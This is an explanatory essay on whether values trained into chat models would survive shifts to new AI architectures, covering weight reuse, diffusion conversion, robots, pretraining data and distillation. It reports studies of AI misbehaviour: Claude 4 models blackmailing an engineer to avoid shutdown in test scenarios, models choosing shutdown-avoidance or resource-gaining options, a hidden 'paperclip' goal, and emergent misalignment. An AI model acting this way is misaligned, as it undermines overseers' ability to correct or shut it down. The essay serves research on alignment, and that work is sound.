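# Whether the values given to chat models would survive a change in how AI is built

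## Where a chat model's values are stored and what a new paradigm would change

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models, neural networks trained first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to act as assistants. Their developers now write down what an assistant should care about, prioritize and refuse to do, and then train it to fit that description. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document for ChatGPT the Model Spec. Some of the people who write these documents have much more capable systems in mind, up to transformative AI, which would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems may not be language models.

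Suppose, for example, that a developer trains honesty into a chat model in 2026, and by 2036 the most powerful AI system in the world is an agent that learned by trial and error in simulated environments, with no human language in its training. The developer's decision may still have influenced that agent. Perhaps a law was based on the developer's written description of honesty, or an older chat model scored the agent's behaviour during training. The decision may also have had no influence. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know what the developer made in 2026 and where it is stored.

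The usual word for what the developer wanted is character. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define it as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. A machine that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character by this definition, so an AI doesn't need to resemble a person to have one. They attribute character to the whole working system, which includes the weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and the scaffolding around them, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and any filters that block certain outputs. They expect most of the benefit of good character to come before AI far surpasses human ability, and say only that it might have a lasting effect on AI beyond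 that point.

### How training puts values into a chat model

Pretraining comes first. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of doing this across a massive body of text as a very powerful auto-complete. No developer writes values into the model at this stage, but the text is full of them, and the network learns them along with a large cast of characters it can imitate.

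A pretrained model is hard to use and can produce harmful output, according to a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Post-training deals with both problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but from conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The assistant is then trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes answers the second model scores highly more likely.

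Human comparisons are slow to collect, and Anthropic replaced many of them with a written text. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic built around its first constitution, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a set of principles. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on comparisons that an AI makes using the same principles. Character training grew out of this method. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* reproduces a description by Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution: the team writes down a trait, and the model invents questions that would bring it out, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. The process uses no human-written examples. Anthropic now has Claude use the present constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including texts that explain it, conversations where it matters, and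 rankings of possible replies.

The remaining stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, appears to have little to do with values. An automatic check scores the model on whether its program passes the tests or its answer to a maths problem is correct. The check does not measure whether the model was honest in reaching the result.

The stages of training interact, as a failure at Anthropic shows. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which stage had produced this behaviour. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it, and came to think that it mostly had not. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of plain chats, which did not cover working as an agent with tools. In that role, the model fell back on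 what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. When they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often under names other than Claude. Part of what post-training had instilled was therefore attached to the Claude character, and the network could still play other characters.

The repairs they tried say something about how a value gets into weights:

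- They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a temptation much like the one in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.
- When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.
- Conversations in which a *user* has the dilemma and the assistant merely gives advice did as well with 3 million tokens as the transcripts had with 85 million.

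To prepare the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step the rate went back up to 19%, so the written text made a difference. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Aydin and colleagues hold that values added after pretraining only coat a structure that is already fixed. Their position paper reports no experiments, and the Anthropic results support about half of their claim. The model reverted to its pretraining where the safety data was sparse. But the documents and stories, which were also added after pretraining, changed the model's expectations at that deeper level. The improvement also lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, though this was an easy test because the researchers had chosen tasks that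 themselves rewarded harmless behaviour.

None of these stages leaves behind a component labelled "honesty" that an engineer could lift out. The nearest thing researchers have found is a direction in the network's internal activity. Lambert describes the procedure for such "persona vectors". A language model writes pairs of prompts, one to bring out a trait and one to suppress it. The researchers record the network's activations (the numbers that pass through a given layer) under each, and subtract one average from the other:

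v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Adding a multiple of v back into the layer while the model writes strengthens or weakens the trait almost linearly, with R² above 0.94. The trait therefore has a location of sorts, but it is a set of coordinates in one particular network, and the same numbers have no meaning in a network of a different shape.

### Target, method and weights

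A developer who trains a model to be honest has a target (what the specification describes), a method (the training procedure) and a set of weights (the resulting numbers). Any of these can outlast the other two. Anthropic distinguishes target from method in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it concedes that its models may end up with flawed values because the specification was wrong, the training was wrong, or both. Lambert points out that one organisation may work hard to follow a mediocre specification while another barely follows an excellent one, and that outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

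Anthropic has so far kept honesty as an aim for its models for five years, while changing its training procedure several times and replacing one set of weights with another. Lambert traces the aim to 2021, when the company's first paper on assistants said they should be helpful, honest and harmless. In its main paper on human feedback a year later, the company trained only for helpfulness and harmlessness, remarking that other techniques might suit honesty better. Constitutional AI followed, then character training, then the long prose constitution of January 2026, which says that "Claude should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This continuity is encouraging for anyone who hopes that value choices last, but it is the record of a single company, and every system in it was a language model. Anthropic also expects the constitution itself to change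 in important ways and some of its present thinking to look deeply wrong in retrospect.

A method can survive without being tied to any particular target. Lambert and colleagues published an open version of character training and used it to turn one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into assistants with various manners, including caring, sarcastic and poetic ones. They also found that different base models converge on similar personas after the same training. A target and a method together can therefore rebuild roughly the same character in weights that never had it, provided the method works on the new kind of network. All the networks in that study were pretrained language models.

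Weights are the easiest to keep but may be the least useful. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. The honest chat model of 2026 could still be on a disk in 2036, but it would affect the new agent only if somebody ran it or built part of the agent from it.

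The three can also overlap. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its own core values. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that this text was not in the system prompt but had been trained into the weights, which Askell confirmed. Here the target was stored in the weights as text. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models also act on such a text. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and so did Opus 4.5.

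Whether scaffolding would survive depends on the new system's inputs and outputs. A system prompt written for one assistant will more or less work in any successor that takes instructions in words, however it is built, but it is useless for an agent without language. An output filter could in principle be placed around any system, but someone would have to rebuild it to handle motor commands or moves in a simulation.

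### The four things that can change

For the question of whether values survive, it is useful to define a paradigm shift as a change in where an AI's abilities mainly come from. People also use "new paradigm" more broadly, for anything from a faster network design to a machine that learns like an animal. At present, an AI's abilities come mainly from human text, with a growing share from reinforcement learning, and a new network design does not by itself change that.

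Four features of a system can change more or less independently. Its architecture is how the network's parts are arranged and how information passes between them. Its training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the probability of the next token or the total reward. Its data source is whatever it learns from. The fourth feature is whether its weights stay fixed after release, as those of most chat models do, or keep changing in use. The table compares typical designs with an ordinary chat model.

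| System | Architecture | Training objective | Data source | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model (carries a running summary from word to word) | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Text-diffusion model (refines a whole passage at once) | Changes in part | Changes in part: restores missing or scrambled words | Same | Same |
| Robot built on a language model | Changes in part: adds cameras and motor commands | Adds imitation of demonstrated movements | Adds robot recordings to text | Same |
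| Reasoning model | Same | Adds verifiable rewards | Adds the model's own attempts at problems | Same |
| Video-trained planner | Changes | Changes: predicts what happens next, then searches for actions | Changes: video in place of text | Same |
| Reward-only agent | May change | Changes: reward alone | Changes: its own experience | May change |
| Continually learning assistant | Same, or nearly | Same, or adds reward | Adds what happens in use | Changes |

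The recurrent language model is an ordinary chat model except for its new architecture. Its developer cannot copy the old weights across, because they fit a different network. But the constitution, the documents about it, the advice conversations and the rankings are all text, and the new network learns from text, so the developer can run the procedure again. Something similar already happens within one company's product line. Kutasov and colleagues developed their techniques mainly on small and mid-sized models, and Anthropic then applied them to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward. They say they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques carry across scales or architectures, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a new architecture alone need not reset the model's values. Those values could be trained into the text-diffusion model nearly as easily.

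A reasoning model is in some ways the more worrying case. It has the same architecture as a chat model and may start from the same weights, but its training puts different pressure on those weights. Kutasov and colleagues warn that as developers scale up training on outcomes, the old chat-based safety data cannot be relied on to generalise as it used to. They also do not claim that their own methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in tasks that encourage it.

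The method begins to fail once the data source changes. A planner that learns from video can't learn from an essay on honesty, and an agent that learns only from reward can't learn from a transcript. Companies have been founded to build both kinds of system. Their developers have to express human intentions through the rule that scores the planner's plans, or through the agent's reward function, which turns events into the number the agent learns to increase. The written description of the target values can survive this change and still be hard to apply. A ban on lying applies only to assertions, and an agent without language makes none. Its developer would have to decide what honesty means for it, perhaps that it does not tamper with the sensors people use to watch it or hide what it is doing while they look. Other values are easier to carry over. Anthropic's requirement that a model not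 undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down is largely about actions, so it also makes sense for a system without language.

Learning after release raises a different difficulty. On the first day, a continually learning assistant can have the full character its developer intended, and the developer can test for it, but its weights then keep changing in response to customers and tasks that no one selected with values in mind. MacAskill and Davidson's definition requires *stable* dispositions, and the developer cannot certify in advance that the assistant's dispositions will remain stable.

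A value choice can also disappear without any technical change. The main objection MacAskill and Davidson consider is that competition for users, profit and military advantage will determine AIs' characters, so today's decisions will not last. They reply that these pressures leave a fair amount of room for different characters, and that which ones emerge depends on what came before: which training data people have already collected, what a company's staff are used to doing, what the public expects of AI, and which AIs help develop the next generation. These influences do not depend on a shared architecture, and some could affect a system that shares no training with a chat model.

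## Reusing a language model's weights in a different kind of system

A developer's value choices carry over most directly to a new kind of system when its builders start from the chat model's weights, replace the parts that don't suit the new job, and continue training. People already build robot controllers, game-playing agents, and language models with new internal designs this way. Whether any values survive depends a good deal on which saved copy of the old weights the builders choose and how much the later training changes it.

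### Why builders start from old weights

Learning by trial and error from nothing is hopeless for many tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, each among 10 options, and the learner gets a reward only if all 20 are right. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/10)^20 = 10^−20

At a billion attempts per second it would wait about 3,000 years for its first reward, and until then it would have nothing to learn from. Now give the learner a prior, meaning an initial leaning towards sensible choices, that gets each choice right 80% of the time:

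0.8^20 ≈ 0.0115

This learner succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can improve it from there. Even a learner whose prior is right only half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts.

The number is huge because the learner gets no reward until the end. If it got a signal after every correct choice and could continue from that point, it would need about 10 random tries per choice, or 200 in all. A prior therefore helps most when feedback is rare.

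Language models have such a prior because so much text describes how people get things done. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) gave ordinary Gemini models control of characters in ten virtual environments, with careful prompts but no training on gameplay. The small model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the large one 7.0%. These rates are low, but even a 3% success rate gives a learner some rewards to learn from.

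### Robots built on vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes in images. Builders turn it into a vision-language-action model, which can control a robot arm, by adding an output for movements. This output is typically seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle, and one for open or closed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the main training stage, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded movements, many of them from people operating a robot remotely. This imitation learning gives the model no practice in judging whether it should carry out an instruction.

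Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested how such robots respond to dangerous requests. They built pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that require nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only, then tested them on both kinds. In simulation, the strongest model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, the averages were 46.0% and 39.6%. When the task was to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin), the robot completed the safe requests 89% of the time and the dangerous one 82% of the time.

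Completion rates understate the problem, because a clumsy robot can attempt a harmful task and fail. So Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point where harm was imminent. In simulation, π0 reached that point in 61% of the dangerous runs.

The experiment doesn't establish that training on movements erased the models' sense of danger. Early in training, the robots completed almost no tasks of either kind, and completion rates for both rose together as the robots became more skilled. Some of the underlying models may never have learned to refuse much. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge that the vision-language model has. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from a separate vision-language model, which recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard when asked to judge the scenarios but missed every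 hazard to property. A direct test would give one model the same dangerous requests in words before and after its robot training.

There is better evidence that the gap appears before any robot training. For *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asks for an answer in words, and the other asks the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image, a kind of output a robot could act on. Across five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes, depending on the type of harm. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt did not close the gap. The weights were identical in both conditions, so the models had learned to refuse but failed to apply this to a different form of output. In its blackmail tests, Anthropic found a similar gap between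 plain chats and work with tools.

Builders can teach the refusal again in the new form. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot starts on a dangerous task, approaches the objects and then returns to a safe position. After training on an equal mix of these and the safe demonstrations, the real robot completed 0.4% of dangerous tasks, down from 39.6%, and did no worse on the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded almost the same, so the robot had partly learned surface cues. In this case, people's idea of what a robot should refuse carried over, but they had to supply it again as movements.

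### Game agents and SIMA 2

SIMA 2 plays video games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* from the picture on the screen. It writes its actions as structured text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements, so it needs no new output for movements. The SIMA Team started from a pretrained copy of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model in Google's main family. They trained it first on recordings of people playing, mixed with data from Gemini's pretraining, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. They found that mixing in the pretraining data was crucial for keeping the model's ability to converse and reason. In other groups' work, training on actions alone had completely removed the ability to converse.

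Much of Gemini's knowledge did carry over to the game agent, SIMA 2. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had learned language from scratch, using descriptions of gameplay. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in familiar games. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 1 managed two of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 managed 26. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French and in emoji, although all of its gameplay training was in English.

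After training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original model on tests of coding, competition mathematics and science, losing 8.4%, 15.4% and 19.5% of the original scores respectively. The team calls these losses modest, which seems generous for a drop of nearly a fifth in science. These tests measure only capability, so they are not a proxy for whether the model's values survived. Honesty or a habit of refusing could have held up better than mathematics, or much worse.

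Which values SIMA 2 began with also depends on the copy of Gemini it was built from. If the "pretrained" copy dates from before Gemini's post-training, SIMA 2 started with only whatever values the network had absorbed from human text, without the assistant's character. It could still have picked up some of that character later, because Gemini Pro wrote the sample dialogue and reasoning that it trained on.

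### Converting a transformer into another architecture

Most chat models are transformers, in which every token can use information from every earlier token through a mechanism called attention. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts.

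Builders can convert a language model into a different kind of system by replacing the attention and keeping the rest of each layer, as *Attention to Mamba* (2026) does. *RADLADS* (2025) describes two training phases that have become common. The new parts first learn to imitate the attention they replace, and then the whole converted model learns to match the original's predictions.

Conversion now requires very little training data. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists two earlier methods that needed about 20 billion and 3 billion tokens of text. RADLADS needs 350 to 700 million, which *Priming* (2026) puts at less than 0.005% of the original model's pretraining data. According to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), the whole appeal of conversion is that it avoids the cost of retraining from scratch.

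The text builders use for conversion may contain few examples of an assistant behaving well. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) converts models using educational web pages, and warns that this may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviour that came from post-training. It says all existing methods for converting models to hybrid designs, which keep some of the attention, share this limitation. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from people who do conversions, but it is not a measurement.

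Text-diffusion models are the other kind of system commonly built from a language model's weights. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and refines the whole block about a dozen times until it reads as text. The DiffusionGemma Team (2026) started from the final, post-trained weights of Gemma 4, an ordinary language model, and used less than 10% of Gemma 4's training budget in tokens (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). This is a very favourable case for inheriting values, because the old weights already contained the assistant's character and the model had gone through the same safety evaluations as Gemini (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

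On a 2026 mathematics competition, Gemma 4 scores 88.3% and DiffusionGemma scores 69.1%. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, like its parent Gemma 4, and it scores 84.2% that way. Most of the loss therefore comes from the new way of generating text, and the weights retain most of the mathematical ability. Anyone could run the same three-way comparison on refusals, since both sets of weights are public. The team's main results instead cover mathematics, code, general knowledge, images, instruction following and tool use. NVIDIA's page for the model likewise describes 15 capability benchmarks, run without safety filters.

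That comparison matters because safe behaviour in an ordinary language model depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. Once the model has written "I'm sorry", a refusal tends to follow. A diffusion model need not settle the opening words first. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracks when words such as "sorry" and "can't" appear as a diffusion model refines its text, and finds that refusal openings are a reliable sign of a safe reply there too. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of a parent model's refusals survive conversion. As recently as September 2025, *A2D* (2025) called safety alignment for these models "largely underexplored".

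### Adding the lost post-training back

Many diffusion models start from a less favourable point than DiffusionGemma. Their builders take a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, so the chat model's character never enters the new system. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, asked whether builders could put the discarded post-training back without any new training. They subtract the ordinary model's base weights from its post-trained weights, which leaves only the change that post-training made, and add that change to the diffusion model:

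τ = A_post − A_base

D_new = D_base + α·τ

Here A is the ordinary language model, D is the diffusion model that began as A_base, and α sets the strength of the addition. The sum makes sense only if the two networks have matching parts. Dream, a diffusion model made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, has the same number of layers as Qwen2.5-7B, and the layers are the same size. The table gives Dream's scores in per cent.

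| Version of Dream | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with no post-training | 49.7 | 20.8 | 59.3 |
| Base plus Qwen's post-training change | 59.2 | 40.2 | 62.7 |
| Dream's own post-training | 63.0 | 38.4 | 57.1 |
| Blend of the two | 72.8 | 45.0 | 58.7 |

A change learned in one kind of network still works in another, even when hundreds of billions of tokens of diffusion training separate the two networks. When an ordinary model and a diffusion model were post-trained on identical data, their weights changed in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarities of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for code, where 1 would mean the same direction). Yet both changes altered the diffusion model's internal activity in noticeably similar ways. If the same is true of values, researchers can't compare weights to find out whether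 a value survived and have to test behaviour instead.

The method works from ancestor to descendant but not the reverse. When Qin and colleagues added Dream's post-training change to the original Qwen base model, Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 62.5% to 56.0%. The method also fails for large changes. Further pretraining on mathematics or code moved the weights 70 to 82 times as far as post-training had, and those changes did not transfer. Character training probably makes a fairly small change, judging by how little data Kutasov and colleagues needed, but this is a guess about size and doesn't show that character would transfer.

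Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) come closest to transferring values this way, in *AR-MAP*. They train an ordinary model on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness, truthfulness or mathematics, and add the resulting change in its weights to a related diffusion model. This change is tiny compared with the one made by converting an ordinary model into a diffusion model, so they multiply it, raising the multiplier until the diffusion model stops getting better at telling the better answer from the worse. The result matches or beats preference training done directly on the diffusion model. Their truthfulness tests are TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and IFEval, which checks whether it follows instructions. A model could do well on both and still deceive someone when it had a reason to.

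Builders could also try to prevent the loss. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) keeps the converted model's internal activity close to the original's throughout training, whereas earlier methods start from the old weights but don't add this constraint. If traits correspond to directions in that activity, as the work on persona vectors suggests, this should help preserve them.

### Karpathy, Sutton and the limits of reuse

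All this reuse is an economic habit, and people in the field disagree about whether it is more than that. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many researchers see language models as a success for that principle, but Sutton does not. According to TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he objects that human bias enters them at every stage, through the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and the design of rewards. He would prefer a system that learns continually from its own interaction with the world, as animals do, driven partly by curiosity.

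Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees that today's leading models contain no single clean learning algorithm that one could set loose on the world. But he doubts the two examples usually given to prove that a system can start from nothing. AlphaZero taught itself Go, but that is a closed game with fixed rules. Animals don't start from nothing either, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes only because evolution has already set up its brain. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he writes in a post that MarketNews reproduces. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but training a model to predict large numbers of internet documents puts its billions of weights into a usable state before reinforcement learning begins.

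Karpathy's argument restates the exploration calculation in biological terms, and it seems right for now. But he calls pretraining only "one candidate solution" to the problem of getting started, and a better one would remove the reason to reuse weights. Cheap simulators that give frequent feedback would weaken the case for a prior, as the drop from 10^20 attempts to 200 illustrates. Builders would also stop reusing weights if inherited habits began to hold their systems back. The DiffusionGemma Team describe their starting point as "a pragmatic choice" that gives up some quality for much cheaper training, and a developer with more money might choose differently. Ending reuse would be a loss for values, since the human bias that Sutton wants to remove includes whatever the developers put there on purpose.

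John Carmack, the programmer of *Doom*, explains in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that he deliberately stayed out of work on language models because he believes in learning from a stream of interactive experience. He remarked that plenty of other people were working on them, and his team had six researchers. An agent built his way would take no weights from a chat model. A text-diffusion model trained from scratch wouldn't either, but it would still learn from human writing.

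## Human and AI-written text as a carrier of values

Values can reach a system that shares no weights with any chat model, as long as it learns from text. The text might be people's writing about AI, a published constitution, or the output of an older chat model that a developer included in the training data. Whether the values carry over depends largely on whether the new system learns to produce such text or only uses it as a source of facts.

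### The persona selection account

To predict text well, a model has to keep track of whoever is writing or speaking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and whether he would put a friend first. They use "personas" to mean the characters that a model learns in pretraining, including real people, fictional figures and machines. Post-training selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines its traits. On this account, the Assistant is still a character that the network enacts, and its traits largely determine how a chat model behaves.

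On this account, training a model on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This would explain why models trained to slip insecure code into simple programming tasks go on to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who slips insecure code into a user's program is probably not decent in other respects. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the broader bad behaviour doesn't appear, because doing what the user asked isn't evidence of malice.

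The most relevant evidence for inheritance is that a description alone can change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Fiction also influences models. The Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a fragment about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock goal of runaway AIs in stories. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged that goal.

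Studies of models' internal activity also support this account. The direction in that activity that marks a model as an assistant exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret the parts of a network that post-training left alone, which would bias this evidence towards their account. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter public statement, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make AIs less persona-like.

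If narrow training on bad conduct can make a model broadly bad, narrow training on good conduct might make it broadly good. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had first trained only to be helpful. In that state it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions:

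- The consequentialist one judges actions by their outcomes.
- The deontological one imposes duties that hold whatever the outcome.
- The virtue-ethics one emphasises excellence, honesty and justice.
- The "Subordinate" one describes an AI that exists to serve people and accepts their authority.

For each constitution, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were answers to harmful requests that another AI had revised to fit the constitution. "Broad" versions were trained on many kinds of harmful request, while "narrow" versions were trained on requests involving only harassment or only illegal acts.

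Every narrow model became much safer in general, and safer even on a kind of request that the team had filtered out of its training data. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. A generic "good assistant" character could explain this, so the team also asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Training on consequentialist refusals made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, and training on deontological refusals did the opposite. The virtue-ethics models agreed with virtue ethics, but the original model already did, so that result is uninformative.

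This refines the persona account, since a constitution can apparently select a fairly specific character from a few hundred examples about a different topic. Some characters also generalise better than others. The virtue-ethics model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained only on harassment. The Subordinate models matched their intended outlook least clearly, partly because the broadly trained one hedged so much. Endorsing a statement is also only weak evidence of how a model would act.

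In this study, Hermes 3, a model built on Meta's Llama, wrote the revised answers, and a Mistral model learned from them. The ethical outlooks therefore passed between two different base models as ordinary text, with no shared weights.

### Changing how pretraining text describes AI

If post-training selects from characters the model learned in pretraining, a developer can try to improve those characters by changing the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faces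 a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options. The misaligned option was always tempting, for example because it let the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Text used in pretraining | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
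|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first column comes close to training on the test, because the team generated about 2,800 documents of each type for every scenario in it. The second column is therefore more impressive. There, stories of good behaviour still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while stories of bad behaviour made no difference. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that what people currently write about AI makes models somewhat worse. But it helped much less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model trained without examples of a dilemma hasn't learned what a good AI would do in one.

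All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 ranked pairs of answers. They were tested on the scenarios that the documents covered, with a system prompt specifying a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

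Developers can wait until the end of pretraining to add good examples. A model given half a billion tokens of them at that stage made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given them throughout. The models with good examples lost an average of two to four percentage points on tests of ability.

This evidence comes from small models choosing between two written options, with one training run per condition. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which matters a great deal in current systems. In a separate test, good examples in pretraining did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

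Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, looked more closely at timing by training models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. Each model was trained only on safe material up to a chosen point, and then also on harmful web pages that an AI had rewritten to explain the danger and on harmful requests paired with refusals. Models that began this material 20% or 60% of the way through were the hardest to draw into harmful completions. The model trained only on safe material throughout was the least safe. The team then trained the models further on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken refusals, and the model that had started at 20% was again among the safest.

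The two studies don't identify a single best moment because one tested whether a model refuses harmful requests and the other tested whether it chooses well in a dilemma about its own shutdown. In both, a model did better when its training text included wrongdoing together with a reason to reject it than when the text included no wrongdoing. Both teams changed only the text, so developers could probably do the same for any network that learns from text.

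### Distillation and AI-written training data

A developer can also train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. This is distillation. In its simplest form the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them, so the student sees only the words that the teacher happened to choose. In soft-label distillation the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all the words it might have chosen. In the version used by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the student writes the text and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions at each position:

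D = Σ p_S(v) · log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to v as the next token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the predictions are identical. This method works only if the two models' vocabularies at least partly match. Plain text is easier to pass on, because any system that reads can learn from it.

AI-written text is already a normal part of training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note that language models now write training data for other models, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge outputs. Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents written by six existing language models, so the new models learned good conduct from AI-written examples. Models can also inherit traits from AI-written text without anyone planning it. Marks and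 colleagues expect that if a developer left an assistant's emotional language alone in post-training, the assistant would mostly imitate its pretraining text, especially the language of earlier AI assistants.

Aydin and colleagues propose that an existing chat model rewrite its successor's entire training corpus as the experiences of a narrator who learns from teachers, friends and family. The successor would absorb the chat model's values along with knowledge from the first token of training. Aydin and colleagues accept that the chat model's values may be shallow, but argue that it will behave well enough as a teacher if no one is trying to manipulate it. That seems too confident, because a teacher model can pass on traits that nobody notices in its text.

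### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

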